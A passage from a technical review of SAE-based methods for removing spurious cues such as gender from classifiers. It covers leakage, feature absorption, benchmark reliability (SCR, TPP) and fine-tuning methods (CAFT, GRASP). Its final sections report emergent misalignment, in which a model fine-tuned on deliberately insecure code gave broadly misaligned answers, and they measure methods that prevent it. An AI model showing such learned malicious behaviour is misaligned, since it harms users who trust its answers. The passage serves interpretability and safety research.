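where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With Δ = 2 and σ = 0.5, the accuracy is 97.7%. If an ablation removes 90% of the difference but none of the spread, accuracy falls to 58%. If it shrinks both by 90%, accuracy stays at 97.7%, and the probe only needs weights ten times as large.

Averaging over tokens can also make a weak trace easier to detect. The median biography has 72 tokens. If gender could be predicted from each token with 58% accuracy and the noise were independent across tokens, a probe on their average would reach about 96%. The real effect is probably much smaller, since neighbouring tokens aren't independent and many contain no information about gender.

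*Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) found that a linear function of the activation can predict part of an SAE's error. This part seems to contain more of the linear features that the SAE hasn't learned yet than the rest of the error does, which would include a missing gender feature. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) found that SAEs trained on clinical text left less of this linear structure in their errors than general-purpose SAEs did, so an SAE trained on biographies might also leave less gender information in its error.

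CircuitLasso's classifier never receives the error, so comparing it with SHIFT's gives a rough check on how much the error contributes to bias. After retraining, CircuitLasso's gender accuracy was within 1.4 points of SHIFT's on all three models, and slightly higher on Gemma-2-2B. The error was therefore probably not a major source of bias in the retrained classifiers. However, the two methods also ablated different features, so the comparison doesn't isolate the error's effect.

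### Features that the search misses

An inspector never sees features whose attribution scores are below the threshold. Many such features together can affect the classifier a lot even if each has little effect alone, especially if they carry the same information.

Suppose a classifier gives a text about a female nurse a score of 12, with 5 points from a pronoun feature, 5 from a feature for female names, and 2 from nursing vocabulary. Ablating either gender feature alone lowers the score to 7, but the loss rises by only 0.001 because the classifier is still almost certain. Ablating both lowers the score to 2, and the loss rises by 0.127. On texts like this one, each feature's effect on the loss would be far below the Pythia circuit's threshold of 0.1, although their combined effect exceeds it. Each feature would have a larger effect on texts where the classifier is less confident, so the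 threshold is most likely to miss both features when the classifier is confident on nearly all its training data.

Boosting a few of a concept's features may be enough to change a model's behaviour, but *SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for SAEs, points out that ablation has to include all of them.

### Splitting and absorption

An SAE need not represent gender with a single feature. It might have separate features for "she", "her", women's names and family words. This is called feature splitting, and an inspector can deal with it by rejecting every one of these features that the search finds. The split can also differ between SAEs. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) allows for this by using a weighted sum of all the features in a second SAE to reproduce the effect of one feature in the first.

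Feature absorption is harder to notice. *A is for Absorption* (2024) describes an SAE feature that appeared to represent words starting with "S" and was active on many of them, but not on "short". On that word, a more specific feature had a far larger effect on the model's output than any other feature. Removing the "starts with S" direction from the specific feature almost eliminated its effect, so it had been carrying the information about the first letter.

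The sparsity penalty encourages absorption. If the feature for a word that starts with "S" includes the "S" direction, the autoencoder can represent the word without also activating a general "S" feature. Gender could be absorbed in the same way. A general feature for female words might be inactive on "midwife" because the midwife feature already includes the female direction. An inspector who sees the midwife feature activate on passages about midwives would reasonably keep it as relevant to nursing, and some gender information would stay in the classifier.

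Ablating the midwife feature would also remove useful information about the profession. It would be better to subtract only the feature's gender direction, as was done with "S". That requires knowing the direction first, and finding it with a probe requires gender labels.

### Gender that later layers restore

As with word deletion, later layers may still infer gender from other hints after the pronoun features are ablated. Ablating features in every layer up to the probe makes this harder, but those features are chosen using the original model. A feature that hardly mattered there could become more important once others are ablated.

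Layers also copy a lot of information from the layers before them. Poduval, Yeung and colleagues (2026), in *ReSAE*, showed that in Pythia-1.4B and Gemma-2-9B, a linear map from one layer can predict much of the variance several layers later. SAEs trained separately on each layer therefore learn some of the same information again. The researchers measured how the layers interact by replacing activations with SAE reconstructions and calculating

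interaction = damage from replacing all the layers together − sum of the damage from replacing each one alone

With ordinary SAEs, the damage from ablating separate layers overlapped strongly, especially when few features were active per token. The Pythia profession classifier has a similar overlap, since ablating either the embedding features or the others gave most of the gain from ablating both. So a gender feature in one layer can look unimportant because another layer has a copy.

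A test for leakage should therefore use the activations that the classifier reads. *ESSI* (2026), which uses SAEs to remove concepts from image generators, checks each edit with a probe on the full activations instead of the SAE features, so the probe can detect the concept outside the features chosen for removal. But this check covers only the edited part of the network, and later parts can restore the concept, so *ESSI* also examines the generated images.

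### Retraining as a stress test

Retraining on the ambiguous set partly tests whether the classifier can come to rely on gender again. Any gender information left in the activations still predicts the labels perfectly, so training favors using it if the new probe can extract it easily.

When SHIFT used the full SAE, gender accuracy after retraining was close to 50% on every model. It stayed near 69% with Muhamed and colleagues' reduced general SAE. The test can therefore detect substantial leakage, and it found no such leakage with the full SAE.

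But a probe can ignore a cue that is perfectly readable. Suppose the profession signal is 1 for nurses and −1 for professors, and the remaining gender signal is B for women and −B for men, with no noise. If training finds the smallest weights that separate the two classes by a fixed margin, a female nurse scores 1 and a male nurse scores

(1 − B²) / (1 + B²)

| Size of gender signal (B) | Gender's share of a female nurse's score | Male nurse's score | Classifier's gender accuracy | New gender probe's accuracy |
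|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 96% | −0.92 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 80% | −0.60 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 20% | 0.60 | 50% | 100% |
| 0.1 | 1% | 0.98 | 50% | 100% |

Once the gender signal is smaller than the profession signal, the classifier gets everyone's profession right and its gender accuracy falls to 50%, even though a new gender probe would be right every time. With real, noisy data, the change would be more gradual. Gender accuracy near 50% after retraining is still good evidence that the remaining gender signal is weaker than the profession signal, but it can't show that no gender signal remains.

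The Gemma-2-2B results may contain a small sign of leakage. Gender accuracy rose during retraining by 0.9 points in Marks and colleagues' experiment and by 0.8 in Yin and colleagues', but fell on Pythia and Gemma-2-9B. Without error bars, differences this small could be chance. Retraining also corrected the badly placed threshold on Gemma-2-2B, which can change gender accuracy by itself.

The original test was also fairly lenient, because Marks and colleagues trained the Pythia probe for only one pass through the data, which probably favours large signals over small ones. Training the probe for longer would be a stricter test, and so would whitening the ablated activations first, since whitening removes the advantage of large signals. Both tests would need gender labels only for the final evaluation. Training the language model itself further would be stricter still, because its layers could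 learn to amplify any gender information that remains.

Retraining has brought bias back after other kinds of removal. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (2025) applied LEACE to all 28 professions in Bias in Bios and measured the gap between men and women in how often the classifier recognised their profession. LEACE reduced the gap from 14.2 to 12.1, but retraining the last layer raised it to 13.1. Retraining also raised the gap from 12.4 to 13.3 with SPLICE, the paper's own method, but lowered it from 13.3 to 12.9 with a third method, SAL.

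A developer without gender labels could also repeat SHIFT on the retrained classifier. The new feature circuit would show which features the classifier had started to rely on, and an inspector could reject any that represent gender. This resembles the loop in INLP, with human judgment in place of gender labels. It would catch gender features that were previously redundant, but not gender information in the SAE error.

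### What new probes find after other kinds of removal

The closest evidence on whether a probe can still read the cue comes from methods other than SAE ablation. Two of the studies below report AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a random example with the property higher than a random example without it. A probe that guesses at random has an AUROC of 0.5.

He and colleagues applied LEACE to CelebA face images, using four image models and 85 pairs of attributes. On new images, which LEACE's guarantee doesn't cover, linear probes reached an average AUROC of 0.538 to 0.554, depending on the model. Small neural networks reached 0.863 to 0.903, so most of the removed attribute could still be recovered nonlinearly.

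*Hidden not Deleted* (2026) found the same pattern in networks that had learned to suppress a feature. After suppression, linear probes were near chance, but a probe made of decision trees still reached an AUROC of about 0.72, compared with 0.93 before. Adding a small amount of random noise to the activations lowered the tree probe's AUROC to about 0.50, which is chance. Before suppression, it had scored 0.915 under the same noise.

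*Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* tested its erasure method on Bias in Bios with several types of probe, each trained from scratch. The probes predicted gender with 54.3% to 56.8% accuracy, compared with 53.7% for always guessing the more common gender. This is stronger evidence of removal than there is for SHIFT, although the erasure method needs gender labels.

The type of probe matters less when nobody has tried to remove the cue. *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough* (2018) trained probes of different sizes to measure how much gender leaked from an image recognition model. A one-layer probe reached 68.8%, and the larger ones reached 70% to 71%. The results of He and colleagues show that the difference can be much larger after a linear method has removed everything a linear probe could use. SHIFT isn't designed to remove all of that information, so both linear and nonlinear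 probes could still detect gender.

The missing experiment needs few resources. Researchers could run the balanced set through the ablated Pythia model, train linear and nonlinear gender probes on half of the activations, and test them on the other half. They should repeat this on the original model and on one with random features ablated, to see how much gender information SHIFT has removed. *What does the Particle Transformer know about QCD?* (2026), a study of a particle physics model, sets a strict standard by counting an erasure as complete only if a linear probe's accuracy on new data is at most two percentage points above chance.

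Measuring how much of the cue remains requires new probes, trained on activations from after the edit. In ESSI, the researchers train a probe on activations from before the edit, then choose the weakest edit after which that probe detects the concept in at most 5% of the images they check. This is a sensible way to choose the strength of an edit, but an edit can stop the old probe from detecting the concept and still leave a pattern that a new probe could learn.

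### Can a suppressed concept be switched back on?

Shi, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *What Remains After Concept Erasure?*, tried to bring back concepts that other methods had removed from image generators. They tested six removal methods on 13 concepts, including cats, painting styles, copyrighted characters and nudity. The experiment had four main steps:

1. Generate images from pairs of prompts that differ only in the concept, such as "cat" and "dog", and record the activations of the original and edited models.
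2. Train SAEs on the original model's activations and find features whose response to the concept became weaker after the edit.
3. Add the original response of a few dozen of these features to the edited model's activations while it generates images of new scenes.
4. Check how often a detector finds the concept, and compare this with adding the same values to random features.

After one method that edits the model's attention weights, the detector found cats in 76% of the images and bicycles in all of them, compared with none of either with random features. Nudity returned in 59% of images, compared with 5% with random features. Van Gogh's style returned in only 15%, and Monet's style and the character Pikachu never returned. These figures are probably somewhat high, because Shi and colleagues tried two ways of choosing where to intervene and reported the better result for each concept. Some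 images also had only the texture or parts of the concept, such as fur without a complete cat.

The experiment shows that the edited model could still turn the added direction into a picture of a cat, even though it no longer produced one from the prompt. Because that direction came from the original model and carried information about cats, the result doesn't show that the edited model still contained a complete representation of a cat.

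By design, SHIFT doesn't change the language model's weights, so the later layers can still process gender as they did before. If someone restores the ablated gender features or switches off the ablation, the original classifier will use gender again. Retraining the probe may make it less sensitive to those features, but the language model still represents gender.

### What else does the ablation remove?

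Removing more features reduces leakage but can also remove information about professions. In a classifier with fixed weights, each feature adds something to the gender signal G and something to the profession signal P. If the threshold stays halfway between the classes, stereotypical biographies have an average margin of P + G and counter-stereotypical ones P − G. A positive margin means the average biography is on the correct side. Suppose G is 5, P is 1, and the developer ablates four features in turn:

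| Features ablated so far | G | P | Margin for stereotypical biographies | Margin for counter-stereotypical biographies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 1 | 6 | −4 |
| Pronouns | 2 | 1 | 3 | −1 |
| Also female names | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Also a mixed gender and nursing feature | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Also nursing vocabulary | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

It is best to stop ablating after removing the mixed feature, even though that feature contains useful information. But the developer has only the ambiguous set of stereotypical biographies, whose margin falls at every step, so they can't use it to find the best stopping point. An inspector might also reasonably keep the mixed feature, and male nurses would then score exactly at the threshold.

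Ablating more features doesn't always lower accuracy further. When *Interpreting Video Representations with Spatio-Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) ablated the features that a video classifier weighted most heavily, accuracy partly recovered at 100 features, because some features had positive weights and others negative ones.

SAE features that respond to more than one concept are common. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation* (Fereidouni, Haider et al., 2026) examines the 80 most active neurons in Gemma-2-2B for each of four parts of speech, including nouns and verbs. About 38% were shared by all four. The overlap was about 18% for SAE features, and lower still with a larger SAE.

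They then compared ways of removing a concept while preserving others. When they set the selected units to zero, SAE features gave a more precise result than neurons in only 19 of 40 comparisons. Their own method reduces each activation instead, multiplying it by

1 − (probability that an activation of this size comes from the target concept)

If an activation were three times as common in texts about women as in texts about men, the probability that the text is about a woman would be 75%, and partial suppression would keep a quarter of the activation. With this method, SAE features did better than neurons in 38 of 40 comparisons. SHIFT sets features to zero, and zeroing benefited least from SAEs in these tests, although SHIFT's human inspector can avoid some mixed features. Partial suppression would need gender labels to estimate the probabilities.

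Retraining repaired most of the damage when the classifier only had to distinguish nurses from professors. This is a lenient test because the two professions are easy to tell apart. It also doesn't show whether the same ablation would harm a classifier for all 28 professions or the language model's own predictions.

Removal has been less successful on harder tasks. *Rethinking Sparse Autoencoders* describes an earlier attempt to make language models forget whole topics, which is much harder than stopping one linear probe from using pronouns. Setting features to zero was ineffective. Stronger changes to several features at once could remove the topics, but the side effects were at least as large as those of existing methods.

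## Can the procedure serve as an automatic benchmark?

SHIFT works better with some SAEs than with others. For example, much of the bias remained when Muhamed and colleagues used an SAE cut to one eighth of its size. Karvonen and colleagues used these differences to grade SAEs. If ablating gender features fixes a biased classifier with one SAE but not with another, the first SAE has probably separated gender from profession more cleanly.

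An automatic benchmark would be useful because nobody knows which features a language model has. Researchers usually compare SAEs by how accurately they reconstruct activations with a given number of active features, but good reconstruction doesn't guarantee meaningful features. *SAEBench* gives the extreme example of an SAE with unlimited features, only one of which is active at a time. It could reconstruct every activation perfectly by giving each one its own feature, but we would learn nothing about the model from those features.

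### Spurious Correlation Removal

Karvonen and colleagues call their score Spurious Correlation Removal (SCR). Computing it takes three steps:

1. Train a probe on a biased set, such as male professors and female nurses.
2. Rank the features of one SAE by attribution score, and ablate the top N that represent the cue.
3. Without retraining the probe, measure its profession accuracy on the balanced set.

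The score is the share of the possible improvement that the ablation achieves:

SCR = (A_ablated − A_base) / (A_oracle − A_base)

Here A_base is the biased probe's accuracy before the ablation, and A_oracle is the accuracy of a probe trained directly on the intended task. A score of 0 means no improvement, and 1 means the ablated probe is as accurate as the oracle.

In the original Pythia-70M experiment, the score for SHIFT without retraining is (88.5 − 61.9) / (93.0 − 61.9) = 26.6 / 31.1 = 0.86. That experiment used many SAEs and a human inspector, so it wasn't an SCR test, but the same calculation works for all of its results:

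| Intervention | Pythia-70M | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|
| Random features ablated | 0.00 | −0.01 |
| Neuron skyline | 0.44 | −0.10 |
| SHIFT | 0.86 | 0.30 |
| Feature skyline | 0.86 | 0.48 |
| SHIFT with retraining | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The Gemma column shows how much depends on leaving out the retraining step: SHIFT scores only 0.30 without it and 1.00 with it.

The small example with one feature for "she" and one for "nursing" is even more extreme. Its features separate gender from profession perfectly, but the probe classifies only half of the balanced set correctly both before and after the ablation, so SCR is (50 − 50) / (100 − 50) = 0. Moving the probe's threshold would raise SCR to 1.

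SCR also provides little evidence about human judgment. In one version of the test, a language model judges which features are relevant. In the other, a second probe trained on gender labels selects the features, as in the feature skyline. Karvonen and colleagues recommend the second version as a fast substitute because most of the features it selects also pass the language model's check. But it tests only whether an SAE has suitable features, not whether anyone could pick them out without labels.

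### Product reviews and a reversed cue

Karvonen and colleagues averaged the score over several pairs of professions, including architects and journalists, so that it would depend less on any one pair. They also added Amazon reviews, where the two properties are the product category and whether the review is positive. A biased set might contain only positive reviews of books and negative reviews of CDs. Other category pairs include software and electronics, and pet supplies and office products.

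The Amazon test used only Gemma-2-2B, because probes on Pythia-70M were poor at recognising product categories. As with the biographies, newer SAE designs did better than the older one. The results are normalised scores, so they don't show how accurate the debiased classifiers were. There is also no comparison with word deletion.

A biased probe doesn't always rely on the property that the researchers regard as the cue. The table shows accuracies on balanced biographies before ablation and after the most successful ablation across all SAEs.

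| Model and professions | Gender before | Gender after | Profession before | Profession after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M, professor and nurse | 0.77 | 0.52 | 0.72 | 0.91 |
| Pythia-70M, architect and journalist | 0.86 | 0.53 | 0.63 | 0.88 |
| Gemma-2-2B, professor and nurse | 0.64 | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.65 |
| Gemma-2-2B, architect and journalist | 0.69 | 0.94 | 0.80 | 0.55 |

On Pythia, the probes relied mostly on gender, and ablating gender features made them better at predicting profession. On Gemma, they relied mostly on profession, so ablating gender features could have improved them only slightly. Karvonen and colleagues therefore reversed the task for Gemma, ablating profession features and measuring how much better the probes became at predicting gender.

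The reversed task is a reasonable test of whether an SAE separates the two concepts. It is a weaker test of SHIFT as a remedy, because a developer who wanted a profession classifier would already have had one with 86% accuracy.

The original SHIFT probe on the same Gemma model leaned towards gender instead, probably in large part because Marks and colleagues chose the layer where the probe generalised worst. Batch size also matters. With large batches, Karvonen and colleagues' Gemma probes predicted gender with less than 55% accuracy, which left almost no gender bias to remove, so they used smaller batches to get a more even mix of the two signals. An SCR score therefore depends partly on the probe's training, even though it is meant to evaluate the SAE.

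### Targeted Probe Perturbation

SCR needs a dataset with two labels per text, one of which can serve as the cue, whereas Targeted Probe Perturbation (TPP) needs only one label with several classes, such as profession. Karvonen and colleagues train a separate probe to recognise each class, then ablate the features that contribute most to one probe and measure how much the accuracy of the other probes drops.

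Let A_j be the accuracy of the probe for class j, and A_{i,j} its accuracy after ablating the top N features for class i. The drop in accuracy is D_{i,j} = A_j − A_{i,j}, and the score is

TPP = average of D_{i,j} where i = j − average of D_{i,j} where i ≠ j

The published formulas subtract in the opposite order, which would give a good SAE a negative score, but the accompanying text is clear that a larger drop for the targeted class should raise the SAE's score.

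Suppose a dataset of many professions includes accountants and dentists, and we test the probes for those two:

| Features ablated | Accountant probe | Dentist probe |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 94% |
| Top accountant features | 60% | 91% |
| Top dentist features | 94% | 64% |

The targeted probes lose 35 and 30 points, an average of 32.5, while the other probes lose 3 and 1, an average of 2. TPP is the difference between these averages, 0.325 − 0.02 = 0.305. If the two professions shared all their important features, each ablation would hurt both probes about equally and TPP would be close to zero.

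TPP is further from debiasing than SCR because it involves no biased classifier and no cue. It also gave odd results early on. Karvonen and colleagues found that an untrained SAE scored relatively well when no language model filtered the features. In *SAEBench*, SAEs trained on a randomly initialised language model scored higher than SAEs trained on the real one. The paper's explanation is that probes on the random model start from much lower accuracy, so the two scores aren't comparable.

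SAEBench has included SCR and TPP among its eight tests since its first release in December 2024. For these two tests, it selects features using labels instead of a language-model judge. Matryoshka SAEs nest small dictionaries of general features inside larger, more detailed ones. SAEBench concluded in 2025, from its main results at N = 20, that they separate concepts best on Gemma-2-2B and that most other designs get worse at this as their dictionaries grow.

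### How much does the score change when nothing else does?

Chanin, a co-author of SAEBench, examined six of its tests in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) and recommended dropping SCR and TPP.

The first check was to run each test five times on the same SAE with different random seeds, so any variation in the score is noise from the test itself. Chanin reports this noise as the standard deviation divided by the average score. The table shows results for an SAE with about 65,000 features on Gemma-2-2B. The last row is for a test that trains small probes on SAE features for 113 classification tasks.

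| Test | Average score | Standard deviation | Relative noise | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCR, N = 10 | 0.174 | 0.008 | 4.4% | 0.031 |
| SCR, N = 500 | 0.351 | 0.022 | 6.2% | 0.086 |
| TPP, N = 10 | 0.025 | 0.010 | 39% | 0.039 |
| TPP, N = 50 | 0.094 | 0.021 | 23% | 0.083 |
| TPP, N = 500 | 0.345 | 0.010 | 2.8% | 0.039 |
| Probes on 113 tasks, five features each | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.2% | 0.008 |

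The last column shows how far apart two SAEs' scores must be, with one run each, for 95% confidence that the difference is real. The relative noise was about 3% to 6% for SCR across all values of N, but 16% to 39% for TPP when N was 20 or less. At N = 10, the smallest reliable difference in TPP is larger than the score itself, so a single run is almost useless for comparing SAEs.

The noise in SCR is easier to manage. A smaller SAE for the same layer, with about 16,000 features, scored 0.287 at N = 10. It beat the larger SAE by 0.113, well over the 0.031 needed to tell two SAEs apart. Detecting smaller differences requires several runs per SAE, which is inconvenient but feasible. If noise were the only problem, SCR could still be a usable benchmark.

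### Scores that fall as an SAE trains

Chanin then trained four SAEs on Gemma-2-2B for 1.5 billion tokens each and tested them at 28 points during training. Two were Matryoshka SAEs and two used BatchTopK, a variant of TopK that limits the average number of active features across a batch of tokens.

After the first 100 million tokens, SCR at N = 10 fell for both BatchTopK SAEs, by 0.065 and 0.033 per billion tokens. The steeper decline adds up to about 0.09 over the rest of the run, which is three times the smallest reliable difference. At N = 50 or more, both SCR and TPP fell for all four SAEs. At N = 10 or less, TPP rose for all four.

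Karvonen and colleagues had checked the same thing and found that both scores increased with training on average. The two results are compatible because Karvonen's SAEs trained on only 200 million tokens and reached about 85% of their final SCR score within the first 20 million, whereas Chanin began measuring the trend after 100 million.

A falling score may be accurate, because an SAE might get worse at isolating gender while it gets better at reconstruction. SAEBench reports that feature absorption increases with training time, and absorption would spread gender over more features. If that is the cause, the decline is a useful warning to anyone planning to use the SAE for SHIFT. But absorption would explain a decline at N = 10 better than one at N = 500, where the ablation can remove many gender features.

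A second experiment compared four similar Matryoshka SAEs that differed in one training setting, with three training runs for each setting. The setting accounted for only 9% of the variation in SCR at N = 10. Differences between training runs accounted for 45%, and fluctuations during training for the remaining 46%. A different setting scored highest in each of the three sets of runs, but this is weaker evidence that SCR cannot reliably separate these SAEs, because it would happen about 38% of the time if the highest scorer were random. Most of the other tests could not reliably separate them either.

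### A perfect SAE with a mediocre score

The most direct check requires activations whose true features are known. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) builds artificial activations from 16,384 known feature directions in a 768-dimensional space. Each activation is a weighted sum of the directions active in that example. Some features are much more common than others, and many form trees in which a specific feature can be active only if a more general one is.

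Chanin trained 35 SAEs on this data, each with 4,096 features, covering five designs at seven levels of sparsity. To measure their true quality, he paired each SAE's directions with the real ones and averaged the cosine similarity of the pairs. He also built a perfect SAE from the 4,096 most common real features and their exact activations.

For SCR, one known feature stood in for profession and another for gender. In some tasks, either property could instead be defined as at least one of two known features being active. The test trained a probe only on examples with both properties or neither, then ablated the N autoencoder features most associated with the cue.

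At N = 10, the perfect SAE scored lower than 11 of the 35 trained ones. The next table gives the rank correlation between each score and the trained SAEs' true quality. A correlation of 1 means the rankings are identical, 0 means they are unrelated, and −1 means they are reversed.

| Score | N = 10 | N = 100 | N = 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCR | +0.65 | −0.15 | −0.64 |
| TPP | −0.03 | +0.46 | +0.60 |

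At N = 500, better SAEs tend to get worse SCR scores. TPP has the opposite pattern and is uninformative at N = 10. A control experiment measured TPP at N = 10 on classes based on rarer features that the SAEs were too small to represent. The scores should therefore have been unrelated to SAE quality, but the correlation was +0.42.

Fixing N, the number of features ablated, in advance may explain much of SCR's failure. The perfect SAE needs at most two features to represent the cue, so a test that ablates ten also removes at least eight unrelated ones, some of which may help the probe recognise the target. An SAE that splits the cue into ten pieces would lose fewer unrelated features. At N = 500, nearly everything the test removes from a good SAE is unrelated to the cue. The missing retraining step could add to the problem, since even an ablation that removes only the cue can leave the probe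 with a bad threshold.

SAEBench had already warned that its comparisons between designs hold for N from 5 to 50 but break down at 500, so the correlation of −0.64 comes from a setting it advised against relying on. At N = 20, which SAEBench used for its main results, SCR was still positively correlated with true quality. But even within the range SAEBench considered reliable, the correlation was −0.31 at N = 50, and the perfect SAE ranked low at N = 10.

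Chanin also tried three variants of the artificial data, and the correlation for SCR at N = 10 ranged from −0.10 to +0.90. He treats this as a further sign of unreliability. But each variant had only five trained SAEs and one set of tasks, and a rank correlation over five items can change a lot by chance.

### What the audit leaves open

SCR and TPP both passed a test that other benchmarks failed. Chanin took a working Gemma SAE and shuffled its directions, so that each feature was active on the right texts but added the wrong vector to the reconstruction. SCR fell from 0.208 to −0.002, and TPP from 0.046 to 0.004. Two benchmarks based on probes and one based on written descriptions gave the shuffled SAE nearly the same scores as the original, because they depend only on when features are active. Detecting this fault is important for SHIFT, because ablation depends on the directions. SCR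 can evidently distinguish a working SAE from a broken one, even if it can't reliably rank the working ones.

The audit is also limited because its experiments on SAE training use a single language model, and each of the four long runs has only one seed. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that their artificial data may lack properties of real activations that nobody has thought to include. In that data, every feature is a fixed direction, which may not be true of all concepts in a language model.

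Chanin's advice to avoid SCR and TPP is still sound for researchers who want to show that a new SAE design is slightly better than an old one. He found the set of probes on 113 tasks to be the most reliable alternative, although it also did not reliably separate variants of the same design. Papers from 2026 still report SCR. *SynthSAEBench* reproduces some of SAEBench's SCR results to illustrate the noise, but also describes such benchmarks as indispensable for developing SAEs.

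SHIFT may still debias a particular classifier even if a benchmark ranks SAEs unreliably, because ranking depends on small differences between SAEs rather than on how much ablation changes one classifier. On Pythia-70M, ablation improved profession accuracy by 26.6 points. If SCR were as noisy there as in Chanin's test at N = 10, the smallest reliable difference in SCR, 0.031, would correspond to about one point of accuracy.

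The procedures also differ in ways that affect the result. An inspector using SHIFT can stop when no irrelevant features are left, instead of ablating a fixed number, and the developer can retrain the probe afterwards.

Adding retraining to the benchmark would make it reflect SHIFT's performance better but might make it worse at ranking SAEs. With retraining, both models in the original experiment score 1.00, so the score could not separate a good SAE from an excellent one. It could still reveal an unsuitable SAE. With Muhamed and colleagues' reduced general SAE on Pythia, the retrained classifier reaches 80.0% accuracy, a score of 0.58.

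## Does it work beyond the profession classifier?

Researchers have also removed unwanted features from language models during fine-tuning, from reward models and from image generators. Few of these experiments repeat SHIFT's central step, in which a person picks out the irrelevant features without cue labels. Most start from examples that differ in a known cue and let an algorithm choose the features, so they test whether ablation works on other cues more than whether a person could find an unsuspected cue.

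### Removing directions during fine-tuning

Fine-tuning continues the training of an existing model on a smaller, more specialised dataset. If that dataset contains a spurious cue, the model may learn it along with the task. SHIFT removes a cue after training, while concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT) tries to stop the model from learning it. Casademunt, Juang and colleagues, who include Marks, introduced the method in *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning* (2025). It has three steps:

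1. Find candidate directions in the model's activations. These can be SAE features or principal components, the directions along which a set of activations varies most.
2. Interpret the candidates and select those that represent something the model shouldn't learn from the data.
3. Fine-tune the model while removing the selected directions from its activations.

Step 3 projects the directions out, as INLP does. This removes more than ablating an SAE feature does, because it also removes whatever other features and the SAE error add along the same directions. Later layers then receive nothing along those directions, so training can't lower the loss by making those layers use them.

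The main test case is emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues found in 2025 that a model fine-tuned to write insecure code also gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions, such as ones about ethics or personal advice. Insecure code is the target here, and the spurious cue is plausibly the malicious intent behind the examples. The prompt that generated them asked for hidden vulnerabilities, as if from someone concealing their purpose. When the researchers presented the insecure code as educational material instead, the broad misalignment did not appear.

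*Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues, 2026) compares CAFT with the paper's own method, GRASP, on a 32-billion-parameter coding model. The task is to write insecure code. The task score is the share of held-out coding prompts on which the model does this, so higher is better.

| Method | Misaligned answers, incoherent ones excluded | Task score |
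|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | not reported | 39.9% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 4.0% | 93.9% |
| CAFT with principal components | 0.5% | 84.8% |
| CAFT with SAE features | 2.4% | 87.3% |
| GRASP, two passes through the data | 0.0% | 86.2% |
| GRASP, three passes | 0.0% | 92.3% |

SAE features preserved slightly more of the task than principal components, but left almost five times as much misalignment. This may be because an SAE splits the malicious persona into many features, and some of them are never selected. Earlier research cited by Gilligan-Lee and colleagues found that a single direction controls emergent misalignment, which would suit principal components better.

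The two CAFT rows probably come from the original CAFT paper, since they lack a second misalignment score that every fine-tuned model in the new experiments has. Ordinary fine-tuning may have produced a different amount of misalignment in that paper's experiments. The best methods also differ only slightly. With 800 answers per model, 0.5% is about four answers, so chance could explain the gap between CAFT with principal components and GRASP.

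### Finding the cue in the weight change

GRASP fine-tunes the model normally, finds the strongest pattern in the resulting weight change, and then fine-tunes the original model again without letting the weights change in that pattern. It needs neither an SAE nor a person to interpret directions.

The experiments use LoRA, a common form of fine-tuning that leaves each weight matrix W fixed and learns a simple matrix ΔW to add to it. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues treat ΔW as roughly proportional to the sum of the examples' gradients, and assume that each gradient has the form

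gᵢ = αᵢ u vᵀ + (task part)

The matrix u vᵀ represents the cue. It detects direction v in a layer's input and adds direction u to the output. The number αᵢ, which varies between examples, measures how strongly example i pushes the weights towards u vᵀ.

The theorem requires the cue to push the weights in the same pattern every time, while the task pushes them in many different patterns. Insecure code plausibly fits, since SQL injection and hard-coded passwords are quite different mistakes. The cue's push must also be much stronger than the task's. The argument that it is stronger is that the model can already code, but nothing about ordinary coding requests suggests malicious intent, so the model has more to learn about the cue.

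Under these assumptions, the top singular vectors of ΔW, which are the input direction it amplifies most and the corresponding output direction, approximate v and u. If the overlap is 1 for a perfect match, the theorem guarantees

overlap ≥ 1 − 2M / (A √r) − (a noise term that shrinks with more data)

where A is the average strength of the cue's push, M is the strength of the average task push, and r is the number of patterns over which the task spreads. If the cue is five times as strong as the task and the task has 25 patterns, the overlap is at least 1 − 2/(5 × 5) = 0.92, ignoring noise. If they are equally strong and the task has four patterns, the lower limit is zero and the theorem guarantees nothing.

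During the second fine-tuning run, GRASP subtracts the cue's pattern from each gradient g:

g′ = g − ⟨g, u vᵀ⟩ u vᵀ

The angle brackets give the amount of the pattern in g. Unlike CAFT, this method does not change the activations, so the model can still use the direction in any way it learned before fine-tuning.

GRASP still has the identification problem. It replaces the inspector's judgment with the assumption that the cue is simple and strong while the task is varied. On the ambiguous set, it would remove the same pattern whether the developer wanted a profession classifier or a gender classifier.

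GRASP removes the strongest direction in the weight change, and every nonzero matrix has one, so it removes something even when no cue dominates. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues say the method correctly identifies nothing in that case, but this is true only of their theorem, whose guarantee no longer applies. They recommend checking for a large gap between the first and second singular values, and a person can also inspect the direction before GRASP removes it. In their two smaller experiments, the first value was on average 2.3 and 2.8 times the second. A gap like this shows that one pattern dominates the weight change, but that pattern could still be the task rather than a spurious cue.

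The first of those experiments fine-tuned a chat model with 1.5 billion parameters on 7,049 conversations containing bad medical advice. GRASP reduced misaligned answers to general questions from 2.7% to 0.5%. The model scored 2.28 out of 5 for following the style of the medical training data, the same as after ordinary fine-tuning. A variant of CAFT that used directions from the weight change reduced misaligned answers only to 1.3%, but its style score was higher than GRASP's, at 2.85.

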